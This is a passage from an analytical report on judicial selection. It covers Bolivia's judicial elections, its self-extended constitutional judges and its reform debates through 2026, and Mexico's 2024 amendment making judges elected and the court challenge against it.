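| Judicial Council | 1,770,039 (32.6%) | 870,192 (16.0%) | 2,782,504 (51.3%) |

Spoiled ballots alone were a majority in all four contests, up from about 41% of the vote in 2011. In the Constitutional Tribunal contest, valid votes ranged from 27.6% in Santa Cruz to 43.8% in Pando. Some of the increase in spoiled ballots was probably a reaction to the term-limit ruling. But most ballots had been blank or spoiled in 2011 too, when there was no such ruling, and the 2017 campaign began before the judges published theirs. As in 2011, the counts do not show which grievance motivated voters.

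### What voters could do by rejecting everyone

To win, a candidate still needed only more valid votes than any rival, as the Órgano Electoral Plurinacional (2017) told voters before the election. All the winners took office, although the nine new full members of the Constitutional Tribunal together received 627,371 votes, or 11.6% of the ballots cast in that contest. In Santa Cruz, Carlos Alberto Calderón won with 137,542 votes, while 805,891 people spoiled their ballots.

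More people spoiled their ballots in the Constitutional Tribunal contest than had voted no in the 2016 referendum. The no vote legally blocked an amendment, so MAS needed a court ruling to get around it. The spoiled ballots embarrassed the government, and LatinNews reported that the opposition was claiming victory, but they had no legal force and no official had to act on them. Voters could not send back the list of candidates or add a name to it. The International Commission of Jurists (2024) considers that the election was not open and competitive, because qualified citizens could not put themselves forward.

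Voters who spoiled their ballots also gave up the chance to affect who won. In La Paz, only 4,855 votes separated first place from third, and 781,651 people spoiled their ballots. Less than 1 percent of them could have changed the winner. But they would have needed a reason to prefer one of the four candidates, and MAS had approved all four. A voter who thought the whole list was compromised could either vote for someone on it or cast a protest ballot that had no legal effect.

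### Was the tribunal captured?

The 2017 ruling is a nearly ideal test of capture because MAS had a very large stake in the outcome, the constitution's text was plain, and voters had just refused to change it.

The most telling evidence of capture is that the two re-election rulings are hard to reconcile. In 2013 the tribunal approved a law that allowed only one re-election, treating that limit as valid and deciding only when to start counting terms. In 2017 it ruled that the limit violated the American Convention. Bolivia had been a party to the Convention since 1979, so any violation would have existed in 2013 too. The difference in 2017 was that Morales had run out of terms and lost a referendum.

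Three of the six judges who signed the 2017 ruling were alternates who had moved up to full seats, which could explain why the tribunal changed its position. They replaced three colleagues who had left during impeachment proceedings, and those proceedings also gave the remaining judges a reason to be careful. Pre-selection alone may not have been enough to capture the tribunal, since Cusi, Chánez and Velásquez had all been on the list that MAS approved and still ruled against the government. Pásara's team had also found other judgments against the government. It seems that control of the ballot gave MAS a mostly aligned bench and that the threat of removal secured some further compliance.

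Capture is the best explanation of the re-election rulings. There is no public proof that anyone told the judges how to decide the 2017 case, and their treaty argument was not absurd, but it is hard to believe that they reached both rulings through sincere legal reasoning. L21 reports another decision in Morales's favour, which ended the duty of officeholders to resign before running for election. These cases are much weaker evidence of how the tribunal handled its ordinary work.

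### Would an appointed tribunal have ruled differently?

The court would probably have ruled the same way if the same legislators had appointed it. MAS held two-thirds of the Assembly, so it could have given the same people the same seats without a popular vote. Herrera Áñez argues that an election from a list the Assembly has approved is no different in substance from appointment by the Assembly. That is a good criticism of the election, but it also undermines Herrera Áñez's proposal to let two-thirds of legislators appoint the judges directly. Merit rules might help, but a party with a supermajority could still apply them as it liked.

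Appointed courts have a mixed record on term limits. Politicians also chose Bolivia's tribunal of 1999, which had a better reputation for independence, but several parties in Congress had to agree on its members. Revista de Derecho de la UCB (2025) lists earlier rulings on re-election in Costa Rica (2003), Nicaragua (2010) and Honduras (2015), all by courts whose members the legislature had chosen. The Nicaraguan and Honduran rulings let sitting presidents, Daniel Ortega and Juan Orlando Hernández, run again. Costa Rica's was less suspicious because it only let former presidents return after a gap. In Colombia, the Constitutional Court stopped a referendum in 2010 that could have given the popular president Álvaro Uribe a third term. Colombia's Senate chooses that court's judges, but the president proposes only a third of the shortlists and two other high courts propose the rest. In Bolivia,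 MAS alone controlled who could be a candidate. An elected tribunal might well have ruled against Morales if the opposition had held enough seats to get its own candidates onto the ballot.

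## Bolivia's self-extended judges and the change of government, 2023 to 2026

The judges Bolivians elected in December 2017 had six-year terms that ended on 2 January 2024. Three weeks before the terms ended, the Constitutional Tribunal extended those of the country's top judges, including its own members, until voters had elected successors. Bolivians began calling these judges *autoprorrogados*, or "self-extended". Seven of them, five on the Constitutional Tribunal and two on the Supreme Court, were still in office when MAS lost power in November 2025.

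### How the judges stayed on

Replacing the judges required a new shortlist, which the Assembly could approve only with two-thirds of the votes. MAS had lost its two-thirds majority in the 2020 election, although it still won majorities in both chambers and its candidate, Luis Arce, became president that November. The party then split between Arce and Evo Morales, who both wanted to lead it into the 2025 election. No faction could write the list alone, which was an improvement on 2011 and 2017. But without a compromise there would be no list, and that gave the sitting judges an opportunity to stay.

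The tribunal added to the delay in June 2023 by striking down Law 1513, which was meant to govern the judicial election (Chuquimia, *Acefalías en el TCP y TSJ se arrastran desde diciembre de 2024*, 2026). On 11 December it extended the judges' terms in Declaration 0049/2023. Each wing of MAS blamed the other. Arce cited the paralysis of the divided party, while Morales's allies in Congress accused him of illegally prolonging the terms of friendly judges (Associated Press, *Bolivia's divisive popular vote for senior judges offers lessons for Mexico*, 2024).

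The practical argument for some extension was that Bolivia would have had no working constitutional or supreme court if every high-court judge had left on 2 January without a successor. A short extension with a fixed end date might have been defensible. But the tribunal let the judges stay until a new election was completed, and its own rulings could keep postponing that election. The International Commission of Jurists points out that international human rights law protects judges' tenure only until their terms expire.

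The Assembly tried again in February 2024 with Law 1549, which aimed for an election on 1 December. Legislators screened applicants from February to August. Opponents filed many lawsuits over constitutional rights, and judges sometimes responded by halting the whole process. The International Commission of Jurists faulted the government and the Assembly as well as the courts. Government officials had publicly questioned whether some legislators were capable of running the process. The Assembly's two screening committees had worked inconsistently and never published the scores of qualified applicants.

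Even so, the Assembly finished its list. On 4 November 2024, the tribunal suspended part of the election. Chuquimia reports that the lawsuits behind this decision came from departmental court judges who had applied to be candidates and whom the Assembly had disqualified. The ruling removed 28 candidates who had already qualified, an average of four for each cancelled seat. The rest of the election took place on 15 December, with 19 of the 26 full seats on the ballot.

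| Body | Full seats | Seats on the 2024 ballot | Departments left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Tribunal | 9 | 4 | Beni, Cochabamba, Pando, Santa Cruz, Tarija |
| Supreme Court | 9 | 7 | Beni, Pando |
| Agro-Environmental Court | 5 | 5 | None |
| Judicial Council | 3 | 3 | None |

In late November the Constitutional Tribunal added that the extended judges would keep their seats wherever no election was held. Each member of the tribunal holds the seat for one department, so cancelling a department's election kept its judge in office. The tribunal's Fourth Chamber issued the injunctions, and its own members held some of the affected seats, according to International IDEA's *After year of delay, judicial elections partially take place* (2024).

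Cancelling the elections for five of the nine seats left the self-extended judges with a majority over the four newcomers. This benefited the chamber's members, but nobody has shown that the chamber chose the number for that reason. The five affected departments had 57% of Bolivia's registered voters, so most voters had no say in who joined the court that rules on whether laws are constitutional.

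### A partial election with mostly valid votes

For the first time in a Bolivian judicial election, most ballots were valid. The figures below, from the Órgano Electoral Plurinacional's *Elección de autoridades del Órgano Judicial y del Tribunal Constitucional Plurinacional 2024*, are for the Agro-Environmental Court, a contest held nationwide in all three elections.

| Year | Turnout | Valid | Blank | Spoiled |
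|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 79.7% | 42.3% | 15.1% | 42.6% |
| 2017 | 84.2% | 35.0% | 13.6% | 51.3% |
| 2024 | 82.0% | 62.7% | 15.5% | 21.8% |

(International IDEA put turnout in 2024 at close to 70%, well below the official count.)

Spoiled ballots fell by more than half, while the share of blank votes barely changed. That fits the earlier evidence that Bolivians mostly spoiled their ballots in protest and left them blank when they did not know whom to choose.

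One likely reason for the drop is that MAS had not written this list alone. In the city of Santa Cruz, an opposition stronghold, fewer than a third of the votes were valid in the 2011 Constitutional Tribunal contest. In the 2024 vote for the Agro-Environmental Court, 71.8% were valid, the highest share of any departmental capital. The share was 73% in Villa Tunari, in the coca-growing region where Morales has his most loyal supporters, so people on opposite sides of Bolivian politics cast valid votes at about the same rate. Voters may also have cast valid votes to remove at least some of the self-extended judges. These motives cannot be separated using the vote counts.

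Voters do not seem to have known the candidates any better than before. An architecture student told the Associated Press that a coin flip would decide her vote. Campaigning was still illegal, but some candidates got around the ban by putting their faces on packs of corn puffs. Regional ties seem to have mattered a lot. Rocío Vásquez Noza, who came first in the election for the Agro-Environmental Court, took 45% of the valid vote in Beni and 34% in Santa Cruz, but no more than 15% in any other department.

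### Rulings before and after MAS lost power

For years, the judges elected in 2017 left in place their predecessors' ruling that Morales could run for president indefinitely. They dropped it in December 2023, the same month they extended their own terms.

They were legally right to drop it, as the Inter-American Court's 2021 opinion had made clear, but they did so when it was useful to Arce, by then Morales's main rival. Arce insisted that the new decision barred Morales from the 2025 election. That reading was controversial because the constitution limits consecutive terms and Morales had been out of office since 2019. According to L21, the tribunal also stripped Morales of the presidency of MAS. Eduardo Rodríguez Veltzé, a former chief justice, told the Associated Press that Arce's administration had colluded with the tribunal to delay and shrink the judicial election.

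On 17 August 2025 MAS suffered a crushing defeat in the general election, and two conservative candidates advanced to an October run-off. LatinNews reported that within two weeks courts had begun ruling in favour of prominent figures on the right. The Supreme Court ordered a review of the pre-trial detention of three of them: Jeanine Áñez, the interim president from 2019 to 2020; Luis Fernando Camacho, a former governor of Santa Cruz; and Marco Pumari, a former leader from Potosí. L21 objects that the order covered only these three, all symbols of opposition to MAS, when many other Bolivians were in jail awaiting trial.

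Paz became president on 8 November. Less than twenty days later, a constitutional chamber (a panel that hears claims about constitutional rights) ordered the immediate dismissal of the seven remaining self-extended judges. The authorities also issued warrants for their arrest. The legal objection to their tenure was almost two years old by then, and L21 notes that no chamber had removed them when the extension began.

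### Party loyalty or deference to whoever governs?

These rulings could mean that Bolivia's high-court judges were loyal to MAS, the party that had put them on the ballot, or that they deferred to whoever held power, which for most of this period was MAS.

Party loyalty explains the judges' conduct under Morales well. It explains December 2023 less well, when the tribunal ruled against Morales, who had led MAS when it chose those same judges. The judges may have been loyal to the party's government and not to Morales personally. But while MAS held the presidency, loyalty to its government would have produced the same rulings as deference to the president, so the two could be distinguished only after MAS lost an election.

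MAS was defeated in August 2025, and the courts changed direction quickly. But seven of the nine Supreme Court judges were new. They had won their seats in 2024 from a list that MAS could not have approved alone, so they may never have been loyal to the party. The August order is therefore weak evidence that MAS's own judges switched sides.

The order need not have been a favour to the next government. Some of the judges may have thought all along that the detentions were unjustified, and felt free to act only once the people who could punish them were on their way out. Political scientists call it strategic defection when judges turn against a government that is about to lose power. Fear and opportunism would have led judges to sign the same order in the same week, and with either motive the rulings depended on who governed.

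Deference fits the whole record better, and self-interest was probably a good part of it. The self-extended judges needed a government that would let them stay, and Chuquimia notes that Arce's executive defended their decisions. Arce in turn got rulings that hurt Morales. There is no public evidence of an explicit bargain, but both sides had obvious reasons to keep the arrangement going. It was over within a month of Arce leaving office.

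Control of pre-selection initially gave MAS judges aligned with it, but that alignment did not survive the party's split. Its loss is not very reassuring, because judges who defer to every government do not check any of them, and a new president could benefit from a captured court without having appointed anyone to it.

Paz's government is an early test of this. According to L21, the removals can be celebrated but can also be seen as another case of political manipulation. Both readings are possible, because the judges had no right to their seats and the chamber acted only after the presidency had changed hands. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that Paz had said in interviews that the government would not interfere in the work of judges and prosecutors. Cases in which his government has a lot to lose would provide better evidence, but the Constitutional Tribunal cannot currently hear the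 most important ones.

### What the removed judges left behind

After the five self-extended members left the Constitutional Tribunal, their colleagues found more than 2,000 case files in their office drawers, some of which had been there for as long as six years. The tribunal's current president, Paola Prudencio, described the discovery in Human Rights Watch's *Bolivia Cleared the Roads, but it Hasn't Cleared the Crisis*. She said the removed judges had picked the cases they wanted to decide and had issued inconsistent and often contradictory rulings. Other judges and lawyers called this "jurisprudence à la carte".

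Prudencio is not a neutral witness, since she sat alongside the self-extended judges for most of a year and has good reason to blame the tribunal's problems on them. Files can also pile up through overwork. But if her account is right, a judge can protect someone by leaving their file undecided instead of writing a bad judgment, and no study of rulings would detect it. Some of these files date from about 2019, so the practice must have begun well before the judges overstayed their terms.

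Human Rights Watch staff saw the rest of the backlog, 22,000 pending cases stacked in the tribunal's basement. That is about four times as many as before the first judicial election. Many are requests to review someone's imprisonment, and people told the staff that a decision can take at least three years. The Supreme Court, a different body, issued the order for Áñez, Camacho and Pumari within two weeks of the election.

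The backlog also has other causes. The justice system received 0.46% of the government's budget in 2024, and lawyers described bribes for routine services such as delivering a notification. Polls put trust in the judiciary at about 12%.

### Seven empty seats

The Supreme Court still has seven of its nine judges, enough to meet as a full court. The Constitutional Tribunal has four of nine. Molina Rea (2026) reported in July, in *Asambleístas departamentales rechazan posible designación de magistrados*, that Prudencio insists the Tribunal continues to function. But it lacks the quorum to decide whether a law violates the constitution.

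A court that cannot strike down laws is as convenient for a government as one that refuses to. Human Rights Watch connects the missing quorum to the road blockades that paralysed much of Bolivia for seven weeks in 2026, since people who oppose a law and cannot challenge it in court can only protest. The empty seats also support one argument for extending the judges' terms, that departures without replacements would disable the courts. But the tribunal itself had cancelled the elections that would have filled these seats.

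Before Paz took office, there were four bills to fill the vacancies. One would have promoted the elected alternates, and another would have given the seats to the presidents of the departmental courts concerned. The new Assembly dropped all four and started again.

In July 2026 Freddy Castillo, a senator from Paz's Christian Democratic Party (PDC), defended a bill under which the Assembly would draw up a shortlist for each department and the president would choose from it. Castillo called it a temporary measure until Bolivia held a judicial election, according to Erbol's *Senador defiende su iniciativa para designar magistrados mediante ternas* (2026). The idea understandably alarmed people, because the president would have picked a majority of the Constitutional Tribunal, and an earlier "temporary" arrangement had already kept judges in office for two years without a mandate. Regional legislators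 opposed appointing the judges. The government denied that there was any bill for the president to appoint them, according to eju.tv's *Gobierno rechaza que exista un proyecto de ley para que el presidente* (2026).

The remaining option is to hold the elections that the tribunal cancelled. A committee of the Chamber of Deputies approved a bill for this on 21 July, according to El Día's *Comisión de Diputados aprueba proyecto de ley para elección de magistrados del* (2026). In June, Carlos Alberto Goytia, a member of the electoral authority, had told the committee that the vote would cost about 180 million bolivianos. He also said that the new judges might serve until 2033, while the terms of those elected in 2024 end in January 2031, so the judges' terms would no longer end together. His third objection was that it made little sense to elect judges under a system that legislators were planning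 to replace.

The mismatched terms might be an advantage, because if seats come up at different times, a party that dominates one Assembly cannot choose the whole bench at once. Goytia's last point is harder to answer, and it helps explain why nothing has happened. According to Diaz Saravia (2026) in *Agenda Legislativa*, the supplementary elections were still uncertain as of late November 2026.

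### Plans to change the constitution

Legislators submitted three competing bills for partial constitutional reform between April and August 2026. All three would change how Bolivia selects its top judges, but they differ on how much detail the constitution should include, as Soraya Santiago Salame (2026) explains in an article for ConstitutionNet, a website on constitution-making. The bill with the most support in the Assembly would "deconstitutionalise" some articles, moving their rules from the constitution into ordinary laws. Santiago Salame opposes this, arguing that Bolivia's main problem has been people in power manipulating the rules. The ordinary law that restarted the count of Morales's terms in 2013 supports her argument.

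Juan Del Granado, a deputy from the Unidad alliance who chairs the Chamber's constitution committee, wants a National Nominations Commission to evaluate candidates for all four judicial bodies and take part in choosing the attorney general and the ombudsman. His bill would also create a compulsory judicial career, raise the courts' share of the national budget to 3% in stages, and stop officials from staying in office after their terms end, according to Condori (2026), in *Del Granado plantea cambiar la selección de altas autoridades de la justicia*.

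An independent commission would address the weakest part of the current system, provided that the governing parties do not choose its members. The ban on overstaying is less promising, because the same judges would interpret it. Human Rights Watch points out that the constitution already prohibited judges from extending their terms, and the tribunal extended them anyway. An automatic rule might work better, such as one that lets named substitutes take over on the day a term expires, even if no election has been held.

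In September the PDC and Unidad agreed on a three-stage route to a constitutional referendum, which eju.tv's *Nace el primer acuerdo por la reforma constitucional* (2026) called the first accord on the reform. The next day Paz claimed that more than 87% of the Assembly supported changing the constitution and the laws, according to El Día's *Paz destaca respaldo del 87% en la Asamblea para avanzar hacia una* (2026). A stable coalition of that size could also approve judicial shortlists without the remaining opposition, as MAS once did, but this one does not look stable. In May, Carlos Alarcón, a Unidad deputy, had complained that the PDC was too fragmented to give Paz a solid majority, according to The Rio Times' *Bolivia's Paz Pushes Reforms at Six Months Amid Social Pressure* (2026).

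The Assembly's slow pace on simpler matters supports Alarcón's view. The Supreme Court sent it four reform bills in March 2026. By mid-October the Assembly had passed one, which lets the courts use old judicial deposits to pay for technology, staff and buildings, according to eju.tv's *Lento avance* (2026).

In November the president of the Senate, Diego Ávila, announced that 2027 would be the year of constitutional reform. Libre, another party in the Assembly, is preparing its own proposal to change more than 110 articles. Any amendment needs approval in a referendum, so Bolivians may vote on whether to keep electing judges. The acting attorney general's term ends on 5 January 2027. The Assembly has not begun choosing a successor, and some legislators have suggested extending the term.

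## Mexico's 2024 constitutional amendment: how it passed and what it changed

In September 2024, Mexico's Congress approved the popular election of almost every judge in the country, whereas Bolivia elects only its highest courts. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador had sent Congress the bill seven months earlier, and the vote came less than three weeks before he left office.

### A president at odds with the Supreme Court

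After the 2021 midterm elections, Morena and its allies had a majority in Congress but not the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution. López Obrador proposed three amendments anyway, on elections, policing and energy, and the opposition defeated all three. The government then tried to get much of what it wanted through ordinary laws, which need only a simple majority, but the Supreme Court blocked those too. In *La tormenta judicial*, a book of essays critical of the reform, López Noriega and Martín Reyes describe what happened to each law.

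The Court annulled an entire electoral law, known as Plan B, because legislators had broken the rules for passing it. It struck down the most important parts of a law that put the National Guard, the federal police force, under the defence ministry. It also blocked changes to the electricity law that favoured the state power company over its competitors, through rulings on amparos (suits in which someone asks a court to protect their constitutional rights). Observers from the Organization of American States, in OEA (2025), also mention a government defeat over a decree that had classed priority infrastructure projects as matters of national security. López Obrador also attacked the justices, several of whom he had appointed, for refusing to cut their pay.

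López Noriega and Martín Reyes think the Court was only applying clear rules and long-standing precedents. But they also criticize its earlier record, saying that federal judges ruled for the governing party in most cases between 1997 and 2018. A Morena supporter could reasonably ask why the Court became so strict once the left was in power. One possible answer is that earlier presidents lacked majorities in Congress and had to negotiate their bills, so fewer one-sided laws reached the Court.

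López Obrador's next attempt was Plan C. On 5 February 2024 he sent Congress twenty reforms, including the election of judges, and asked voters to give Morena and its allies two-thirds of the seats in the June election.

### What was wrong with the old system

The bill blamed impunity on courts that lacked real independence and had grown distant from society. Flores (2026), in *La reforma judicial y las no-elecciones judiciales en México*, traces how Mexico chose its justices before the amendment. State legislatures helped choose them until 1928, when the president began to appoint justices with the Senate's approval. From 1994, two-thirds of the senators present had to agree on one of the president's three candidates. If the Senate rejected two lists, the president picked someone from the second. A president with a loyal third of the Senate could therefore block any agreement and then choose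 alone.

The old system for appointing lower federal judges was better than its reputation. Until 1994, Supreme Court justices filled these posts through favours and recommendations. A reform that year created the Federal Judicial Council to run the courts, discipline judges and set up a merit-based career. López Noriega and Martín Reyes credit it with making the bench more professional and independent, but they concede that nepotism, influence-peddling and corruption survived at every level, including the Supreme Court. Flores, who also opposes the 2024 amendment, agrees with its supporters that the judiciary suffered from elitism, racism and favouritism. The president of the Supreme Court also chaired the council, which fed suspicion that judges protected one another.

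These concessions are better evidence of the problem than the government's speeches, because the people who made them wanted to keep career judges. But they do not show that elections were the remedy. A ban on hiring relatives or an outside majority on the council would have addressed nepotism more directly.

The courts had few defenders among the public. Even in the best year of the Latinobarómetro surveys, only 40% of Mexicans had some or much trust in the judiciary, according to Driscoll and colleagues. Ríos-Figueroa, one of those colleagues, says federal judges were considerably less corrupt than state judges, and that the worst corruption was among prosecutors and police. The public confused these groups, and López Obrador took advantage of this by constantly attacking federal judges. Three polls in June 2024, one of them Morena's own, found that about 80% of respondents supported the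 reform, though only half had heard of it before.

### How 58% of the vote became a supermajority

Mexico's Chamber of Deputies has 500 seats. Each of 300 districts elects one deputy, and parties fill the other 200 seats from lists according to their share of the national vote. Under Article 54 of the constitution, a party's share of the seats may not exceed its share of that vote by more than eight percentage points.

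Morena ran joint candidates with the Labour Party (PT) and the Greens. Each winner counted towards the party that registered them, so a Green deputy might have won mostly with Morena voters' support. The National Electoral Institute (INE), which organises elections, applied the eight-point cap to each party separately. The table's vote shares come from INE (2024) and its seats from Político MX's *¡Morena tendrá mayoría calificada!* (2024).

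| Party | Share of vote | Seats | Share of seats | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morena | 43.6% | 236 | 47.2% | 3.6 |
| Greens | 9.0% | 77 | 15.4% | 6.4 |
| PT | 5.8% | 51 | 10.2% | 4.4 |
| All three | 58.4% | 364 | 72.8% | 14.4 |

No single party in the coalition exceeded the cap, but the coalition as a whole was well over it. The Greens got five more seats than the conservative National Action Party (PAN), which had won twice as many votes. ConstitutionNet's *Bargaining Among Partners* puts the coalition's excess at more than double the cap. That figure is correct if vote shares are calculated from all ballots cast, but the constitution excludes spoiled ballots and votes for the smallest parties.

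The opposition wanted the cap to apply to the coalition as a whole. Palco Quintanarroense reported that Jorge Alcocer, an elections specialist, complained that officials were treating a limit as a prize and giving one to each ally. According to 24 Horas (2024), the PAN's representative also accused the INE of inconsistency for reading the eight-point rule literally but interpreting the rule that reserves list seats for parties with candidates in at least 200 districts.

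The INE argued that Article 54 refers to parties and that officials had applied it that way in earlier elections. The Electoral Tribunal (TEPJF), which settles election disputes, considered the case for a coalition-wide cap and upheld the INE's allocation by four votes to one, according to De Santiago Freda (2024), in *TEPJF valida supermayoría a Morena y aliados en la Cámara de Diputados*. This was probably the safer legal choice, since a new reading after the count would have changed the rules to deny a known winner its supermajority, but the ruling still defeated the purpose of the cap.

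A coalition-wide cap might not have blocked the amendment. It would have left the coalition with 332 seats (66.4%), two short of the 334 needed for two-thirds of a full chamber. But the constitution counts only the members present, so the absence of two opponents would have given the coalition two-thirds. Article 54 also bars any party from holding more than 300 seats, and the coalition would have fallen well short only if the INE had also applied that limit to the coalition as a whole.

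The Senate has 128 members and no such cap. The coalition had won 83 seats and needed 86 votes at full attendance. Two senators elected for a small opposition party joined it in late August, and on the night of the vote Miguel Ángel Yunes Márquez of the PAN announced he would support the amendment. It passed 86 to 41. One opposition senator, Daniel Barreda, was absent because police had arrested his father. His absence lowered the threshold to 85, which the coalition could have reached without Yunes Márquez. Opposition parties called the arrest a kidnapping and alleged that their senators had faced threats and attempted bribes.

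ConstitutionNet points out that the supermajority depends on Morena's two smaller allies, especially in the Senate, so they now have the veto that the opposition lost. This still restrains Morena somewhat, but it doesn't protect a court that all three parties want to replace.

### From bill to constitution

| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 February | López Obrador sends the bill to Congress |
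| 2 June | Claudia Sheinbaum and the governing coalition win the general election |
| 27 June to 8 August | Legislators hold nine public forums on the reform |
| 26 August | A committee of the outgoing Chamber approves the text, 22 to 16 |
| 1 September | The new Congress takes office |
| 4 September | The Chamber of Deputies passes the amendment, 357 to 130 |
| 11 September | The Senate passes it, 86 to 41 |
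| 12 September | The seventeenth of 32 state legislatures approves it, completing the majority required |
| 13 September | Congress declares it adopted |
| 15 September | López Obrador publishes it |

Federal judges voted to strike in August. Protesters blocked the entrance to the Chamber of Deputies, so deputies debated in a gymnasium. When other protesters stormed the Senate, senators moved to another building and voted at about four in the morning. Oaxaca's legislature approved the amendment within hours. By the time of the formal declaration, 23 state legislatures had approved it, according to Cámara de Diputados (2025), while Querétaro and Jalisco had voted against it.

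In the prologue to López Noriega and Martín Reyes, the Argentine constitutional scholar Roberto Gargarella compares the legislators to a notary's office that certifies whatever the executive sends. The comparison is a little unfair to Congress, which had held forums over the summer, but it fits the state legislatures better. Constitutional amendments in Mexico also need approval from the state legislatures as a separate check, and a majority of them approved this one in less than a day. The new deputies had three-year terms, so the only deadline was the end of López Obrador's term.

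### What the amendment changed

*Decreto por el que se reforman, adicionan y derogan diversas disposiciones* (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2024) contains the amendment's full text. These are its main changes to the federal courts.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| How judges get their posts | Justices: the president and the Senate. Most others: a career based on exams | Popular vote |
| Supreme Court | 11 justices with 15-year terms, working in chambers or as a full court | 9 justices with 12-year terms, working only as a full court |
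| Votes to strike down a law | 8 of 11 | 6 of 9 |
| Running the courts | Federal Judicial Council | A five-member administrative body |
| Disciplining judges | Federal Judicial Council | An elected Disciplinary Tribunal |

The decree set the first election for June 2025. Voters would choose the whole Supreme Court, the Disciplinary Tribunal, part of the Electoral Tribunal, and half of the circuit magistrates and district judges, who do most of the federal courts' work. The other half would face election in 2027. The Senate would choose which of these posts went first, starting with vacancies and planned retirements and drawing lots for the rest. State judges also had to face election by 2027, and only administrative, agrarian and military judges were exempt. Committees named by the three branches of government would screen the federal candidates.

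Sitting judges went onto the ballot automatically unless they declined. Those who declined or lost would leave when the winners took office on 1 September 2025, even if their terms had not ended. Circuit magistrates and district judges would get three months' pay plus 20 days' pay for each year of service. Supreme Court justices would lose their retirement pay unless they resigned before applications closed, so a justice who stood and lost would get none. Judges could be removed this way without any showing of wrongdoing, although judicial tenure exists mainly to prevent removal without cause.

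The senior judges of the Electoral Tribunal, who had just upheld the coalition's seats, could stay in office until 2027. This looks like a favour, but it also had a practical reason: somebody had to settle disputes over the 2025 vote.

The new rules for the Supreme Court are less one-sided than their critics suggest. Justices cannot stand again, which removes one reason to seek popularity. The first justices' terms are also staggered. Newcomers leave in 2033 or 2036, depending on how many votes they won, while sitting justices who win a seat serve out their original appointments, extended to the next election where necessary. Striking down a law used to take eight of 11 votes and now takes six of nine, so four justices can still save a law, but four is a larger share of the smaller court. One drawback is the loss of the court's chambers, which used to decide most cases, and faster than the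 full court.

Circuit magistrates and district judges serve nine years and may run for re-election at the end of each term. *The Federalist 78*'s warning about judges who "consult popularity" applies to them much more than to the justices.

The amendment also weakened the amparo. Judges can no longer suspend a law for everyone while an amparo case continues, and a ruling that the law is unconstitutional protects only the person who sued. A government can keep applying the law to everyone else until the Supreme Court strikes it down, which takes six votes.

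The president names one of the administrative body's five members, the Senate names another by a two-thirds vote, and the Supreme Court names the other three. The body decides how many courts there are and where, manages staff and draws up the budget. One party could end up choosing all five members if it held the presidency and two-thirds of the Senate, and the Court was aligned with it.

The Disciplinary Tribunal has five members, elected nationally for six years. It can fine, suspend or dismiss judges, though it cannot remove Supreme Court justices or electoral magistrates. Some of the grounds are broad, such as conduct contrary to "professionalism or excellence". Three members hear a case first, and the accused judge may then appeal to all five. The full tribunal decides by four votes, so a unanimous sanction can be reversed only if at least two of the original three change their minds,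 unless they have to step aside. No other court can review the outcome. Flores accepts that an independent tribunal was a sensible response to judges who shielded each other, but suspects that this one will be dependent on somebody other than the Supreme Court.

Two smaller changes capped judges' pay at the president's salary and let the administrative body hide the identity of judges in organised-crime cases.

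### The challenge in the courts

Judges tried to stop the amendment before Congress had passed it. On 31 August a judge in Morelos ordered legislators to halt the debate, and on 5 September a judge in Colima provisionally barred publication of the decree until a hearing in October. Congress debated it anyway, and López Obrador published it, as Palco Quintanarroense reported. Morena's leader in the Chamber, Ricardo Monreal, argued that amparos do not apply to constitutional amendments. This was a serious legal argument, but such arguments are usually made in an appeal. The judges also had a conflict of interest, since the amendment would remove many judges from office.

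In October three opposition parties, a group of Zacatecas legislators and a local party from Coahuila asked the Supreme Court to annul the amendment. On 28 October Justice Juan Luis González Alcántara Carrancá published a draft ruling that would have let voters elect the Supreme Court, the Disciplinary Tribunal and the Electoral Tribunal, but struck down the election of circuit magistrates and district judges. It would also have removed the amendment's limits on amparo and its provision for anonymous judges.

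By then Congress was already working on a new amendment that barred any challenge to a constitutional amendment, by amparo or otherwise, and applied to cases in progress. The Senate passed it on 24 October and the Chamber on 30 October. Twenty-three state legislatures had approved it by 31 October, when the government published it.

The Court met on 5 November. Its minutes, SCJN's *Sesión Pública Núm. 99* (2025), show that the justices argued for most of the day about whether they could hear the case. González Alcántara said the new bar did not apply, because the case had passed from preparation to judgment a day before the government published the bar. Justice Lenia Batres replied that a case is in progress until the Court rules.

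The harder underlying question was whether the power to amend the constitution has any limits. The Court's president, Norma Piña, argued that Congress and the state legislatures get their powers from the constitution and cannot use them to destroy its basic principles. Justice Alberto Pérez Dayán thought that annulling the amendment would answer one folly with another, because nobody had given the Court that power (Animal Político, 2024).

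The justices voted seven to four to hear the case, which broke with a position the Court had held for 30 years, as Palco Quintanarroense noted. A court that drops its precedent just when its members' jobs are at stake deserves some suspicion, and so did Bolivia's Constitutional Tribunal when it ruled on re-election. But the draft before the Mexican justices would have left their seats open to election, which counts in their favour.

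The four dissenters said they would also vote against the draft, so it could get seven votes at most. The Court then had to decide how many votes the draft needed. Under the old rules, annulling a law took eight, but the amendment under challenge was already in force and had cut this to six. Justice Yasmín Esquivel argued that an amendment should be at least as hard to annul as a law, and that the Court still had eleven members. González Alcántara replied that the amendment kept an eight-vote rule for two of the old Court's decisions during the transition, and this was not one of them. The legal scholar Pedro Salazar also pointed to the six-vote rule in a column excerpted in SCJN (2024).

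González Alcántara had the stronger textual argument on this point, but lost by six votes to five. Two justices who had wanted to hear the case, Luis María Aguilar and Jorge Mario Pardo, joined the four dissenters in requiring eight votes. Court employees outside called Pérez Dayán a traitor, according to Expansión (2024), but his vote mattered only because Aguilar and Pardo backed the higher threshold. If six votes had been enough, the draft could have passed without him.

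The Court dismissed the challenge without ruling that the amendment was valid. Monreal nonetheless said the result proved Morena right. Eight votes against the amendment probably would not have stopped the election, because Sheinbaum and Morena's leaders in Congress had already said they would ignore a ruling against it.

The October bar on court challenges to constitutional amendments will still apply after this dispute ends. On its face, it covers every amendment, even one that fell short of the required two-thirds vote, and it would bind a fully independent Supreme Court as much as a captured one.

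### The government's defence and the replies from abroad

At the signing, López Obrador said that both chambers and most state legislatures had approved the amendment, as the constitution requires (Plaza de Armas, 2024). He argued that an oligarchy had ruled Mexico behind a façade of democracy and that the people would now decide (El Quintana Roo). Supporters told the OEA observers that voters had endorsed the reform by electing Sheinbaum, whose platform included it. Some candidates who disliked the idea of electing judges also told the observers that the elections had given them a chance to join the judiciary that they could hardly have had before.

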